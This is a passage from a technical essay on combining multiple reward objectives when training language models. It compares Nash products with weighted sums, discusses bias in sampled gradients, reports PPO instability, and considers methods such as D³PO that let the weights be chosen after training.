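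The argument extends to tasks with many steps. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The lists of frequencies that policies can achieve form a convex set with flat sides, and average rewards are linear in the frequencies.

The argument also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty is a convex function of the policy. Maximising the logarithm of the Nash product of average rewards, minus a KL penalty, therefore gives a policy of the form $\pi_0\exp\big((w_1r_1+w_2r_2)/\beta\big)$. Nobody could tell from the finished policy whether the developer had used a Nash product or a weighted sum.

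This also weakens the earlier objection that no weighted sum ranks B first when B scores (7, 2.4). The mixture of A and C that met the average limit has averages of (7.18, 2.41), which beat B on both rewards, so there is no good reason to choose B if only averages matter.

The argument does depend on being able to mix. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) warns that where the set of trade-offs bulges inwards, a weighted sum finds only the extremes. The set can bulge inwards if an agent must do the same thing every time. But a chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still favour one reward on some prompts and the other reward elsewhere, so its average rewards over many prompts are much like those of a random mixture.

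### Why a developer may still need the non-linear rule

Suppose the best achievable averages in a task lie on the line $J_1+2J_2=12$. Substituting $J_1=12-2J_2$ into the Nash product $J_1J_2$ gives $(12-2J_2)J_2$, which is highest at $J_2=3$. The optimum is therefore (6, 3), with a product of 18. The slopes of $\log J_1+\log J_2$ at that point are $1/6$ and $1/3$, so the supporting weights are in the ratio 1:2.

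Yet with those weights, the sum $J_1+2J_2$ is 12 at every point on the line, including (12, 0), where the Nash product is zero, and (6, 3), the Nash optimum. The Nash optimum is one of the policies that maximise the weighted sum, but training on the sum does not favour it over the others.

A KL penalty breaks the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the right point. Suppose there are two responses, scoring (12, 0) and (0, 6), and the starting model gives the first 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the average scores, minus the penalty, gives the first response 52% of the time. Its supporting weights are in the ratio 1:2.14. If the developer instead uses weights of $1/6$ and $1/3$, an error of only about 7% in the ratio, both responses have a total of 2 and the policy stays at 80%.

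The exact weights matter less where the best averages form a corner. With the original A, B and C, always giving B (7, 3) maximises the Nash product of the averages, and its supporting weights are in the ratio 1:2.33. B also wins under any ratio between 1:1.5 and 1:3, so the weights only need to be roughly right.

A more practical problem is that the developer has to know the optimum to calculate the slopes there. The right weights also change when the model improves. Suppose better data makes the second reward easier to earn, so that the line becomes $J_1+J_2=12$. The Nash optimum moves to (6, 6), with equal weights. A developer who kept the old ratio of 1:2 would end up at (0, 12), again with a Nash product of zero. Someone who cares about a particular rate of exchange should fix the weights, and someone who cares about balance should fix the function and let the weights follow. (Limits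 on average rewards also produce weights that adjust during training.)

The supporting-weights argument also doesn't apply when each response is transformed separately. Adding square roots for each response picks P over Q, but Q has higher averages for both Ann and Ben, so no positive weights on their utilities can make P's total higher. Defending the sum with this argument therefore doesn't answer Wang and colleagues, who apply a log-sigmoid to every response separately.

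### Training when the function applies to averages

Transforming each response's rewards before averaging fits ordinary training, because every response still gets one number as its reward. Transforming the averages instead doesn't give each response its own reward, because a response's value then depends on the policy's other responses.

The usual solution follows from the slopes. The gradient of $W$ is

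$$\nabla W(J)=\sum_i w_i(J)\,\nabla J_i,$$

where $\nabla J_i$ is the direction that raises the average of reward $i$ fastest. At each step, the developer estimates the current averages, calculates the slopes, and trains briefly on the rewards weighted by those slopes. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call the result a pseudo-reward because it changes with the policy. They also point out that the best policy may have to be random, which rules out standard methods that look for the single best action in each state.

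Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, also change the weights, but they set them by measuring how far the current averages are from a chosen target, such as an average of at least 4 on each reward. If the averages are (8, 2), the nearest point that meets the target is (8, 4), so the next round puts all its weight on the second reward. If that round produces (2, 5), the weight moves to the first. Each round only has to maximise a weighted sum, which developers can do with little computation by combining policies trained on single rewards, as Shi and colleagues do. Combining the policies from successive rounds brings the averages towards the target.

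Their paper also shows how easily the order can change unnoticed. It first proposes maximising a power mean of each response's rewards, then applies the same power mean to expected rewards. With square roots, the first version picks P and the second picks Q. Xiong and Singh describe the second as an alternative way to measure performance. They also need a zero for each reward, which comparisons don't supply, so they set it by assuming that a known base policy has the same average on every reward.

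### Why sampled averages bias the gradient

The developer has to estimate the true averages from samples. If the function is non-linear, the estimated slope is biased, even when the estimated averages are unbiased.

For example, suppose a reward is 1 or 3 with equal chance, so its true average is 2. The slope of the logarithm is one over the average, which is 0.5 here. If the developer estimates the average from a single response, the slope is 1 half the time and $1/3$ the other half, which averages 0.667. With two responses the expected slope is 0.583, and with four it is 0.538. In all three cases, the reward gets too much weight on average. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem because its slopes are constants.

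Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how the bias increases the number of samples needed for training. For the broadest class of functions they consider, they can guarantee only that the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Keeping it small takes a large batch at every step, and earlier guarantees required a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Under those guarantees, halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with 4 times in ordinary reinforcement learning.

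Their remedy, from March 2026, gets the accuracy of a large batch from a small average number of samples. The algorithm estimates the slope from one episode, then adds a random correction. It draws a level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, samples $2^q$ episodes, and calculates the slope twice, from all of them and from the first half. It multiplies the difference by $2^q$ and adds it to the first estimate. Level $q$ comes up with probability $2^{-q}$, so the multiplication cancels out on average and the corrections form a chain:

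$$0.667+(0.583-0.667)+(0.538-0.583)=0.538.$$

That is the expected slope from four responses in the example. With a cap of 1,024 episodes, the algorithm samples about 10 on average and has the same bias as a batch of 1,024. The number of samples needed falls to roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the variance of this estimate grows with the logarithm of the cap, while the variance of an ordinary estimate falls as the batch grows.

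Many welfare functions don't need the remedy. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that if the function's curvature changes smoothly, the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, and ordinary batches are enough. The bias in the example roughly follows this pattern. The result covers the whole isoelastic family, including the Nash product, as long as the averages stay above some positive minimum. The remedy could help with a squared penalty for falling below a limit, because the penalty's curvature changes abruptly at the limit. Neither result covers maximin, whose slopes jump.

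For language models, the size of the bias depends on what the developer averages over. In the example, the error in the slope is less than 0.1% when averaging over a batch of 512 responses, but 7.5% when averaging separately for each prompt with only four responses per prompt. The proofs also assume that changing the model's parameters in any direction measurably affects its behaviour, which is hard to guarantee for a large network.

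### Reports that non-linear rules destabilise PPO

In February 2026, Ambadkar and colleagues described several attempts to use non-linear combinations with PPO on standard control tasks, none of which worked well. PPO keeps each update small by clipping its training objective. Once an action has become, say, 20% more likely than before the update, making it even more likely does not increase the objective further.

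One attempt weighted each objective as the Nash product does, by one over its margin above a worst-case value. Margin estimates are poor early in training, and estimating a true margin of 0.2 as 0.1 doubles the weight. Capping the weights made training steadier but meant it no longer optimized the Nash product. Another attempt replaced the weighted sum of the objectives' training losses with a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. Training became unstable when the function was strongly curved, and reducing the curvature enough to avoid this gave the same result as a weighted sum. Ambadkar and colleagues blame the instability on the clipping threshold, which suits fixed weights and can't compensate when the weights change from batch to batch.

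These are useful warnings but weak evidence against non-linear rules. The paper describes the failures in words, without figures, and the tasks didn't involve language models. The log-sum-exp experiment is also a poor test of a rule that favours neglected objectives. As printed, the formula gives most weight to the objective with the highest clipped score, although the paper describes it as emphasising the worst. That score also estimates how much the current update will help an objective, which is a poor guide to how well the policy already does on it.

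By contrast, when *C-MORAL* trained a language model to design molecules, using the arithmetic mean of the scores made training unstable and let some properties collapse, with both GRPO and GDPO. The geometric mean and the smooth minimum gave steadier training and kept every property within its safe range. The two results are compatible because the papers apply the function at different points. *C-MORAL* combines each molecule's scores before training, so the algorithm receives an ordinary reward, whereas Ambadkar and colleagues changed the losses or the weights inside PPO.

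Milosevic and Scherf dispute the idea that algorithms like PPO are unsuited to functions of averages. These algorithms already take small steps and treat the objective as a straight line near the current policy, so they argue that a curved objective is no harder to optimize if the slopes are recalculated after each step. They demonstrate this with an agent on a five-by-five grid, which is far simpler than a language model. Still, their argument suggests that a developer could avoid the failures Ambadkar and colleagues describe by estimating the averages over many batches, holding the weights fixed during each update, and changing them slowly between updates. The clipping would then work as it does with any weighted sum.

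### Keeping the scores separate until use

Ambadkar and colleagues instead went back to linear weights, but applied them later. Their method, D³PO, calculates a clipped objective for each reward and then takes the weighted sum. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one reward and −0.9 on another, with equal weights. Standard PPO computes a total advantage of +0.05 and stops raising the action's probability once it has passed the clipping threshold. At that point, D³PO ignores the first reward but still applies the second, so it moves the probability back down.

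They found that adding first cancelled 50% to 65% of the total size of the advantages in some tasks. But equal and opposite advantages should cancel if the developer values the two rewards equally, so cancellation isn't a fault in itself. The hypervolume results are more persuasive. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a method covers, so higher is better. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to balance speed against energy use, it was 1.50 when they added first, 2.67 when they normalised each reward before adding, and 3.76 when they clipped each reward separately. On a simpler hopping robot, the figures were 1.23, 1.25 and 1.30. Each figure is an average of five runs.

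D³PO also gives the policy the weights as an input. The policy is trained on many different weightings, so a user can later change the weights to adjust the agent's behaviour without retraining. A separate term in the loss penalises the policy for behaving the same way under different weights. Without this term, the humanoid learned a single compromise that did not change with the weights.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to delay choosing the weights. If a model estimates the probability that a response is harmful, a developer can use it with different blocking thresholds. If letting a harmful response through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any response with a probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A developer who builds the 9:1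 ratio into training may get a model that no longer separates cases that matter at other thresholds, and nobody can recover that information later.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good as building them in, for every user who maximises expected utility. The main condition is that building in preferences makes extra information less valuable to the learner, which is not true of some common ways of weighting errors. The conclusion can also reverse when people find it hard to use probabilities well, because a model with built-in preferences saves them effort. For RLHF, he argues that training on one fixed weighting makes a model less useful when its users' objectives differ or change.

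A developer can also postpone choosing a non-linear rule. If the rule applies to each response, the model can write several candidates, the reward models can score them separately, and the system can return the one that the chosen function ranks highest. Wang and colleagues did this in their experiment without training. The procedure takes more computation at every use, and it can only pick from the candidates the model writes. If the rule applies to averages, the developer can use a portfolio, which Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. A portfolio is a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of welfare functions. People can then compare a few actual policies without first agreeing on a value for $\alpha$.

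Leaving the weights open also means deciding who may set them. Letting users choose how brief or formal the answers are harms no one else, but letting them set the weight on harmlessness to zero could. A developer would therefore have to restrict the range of that weight or keep a fixed limit on harm that users can't change.
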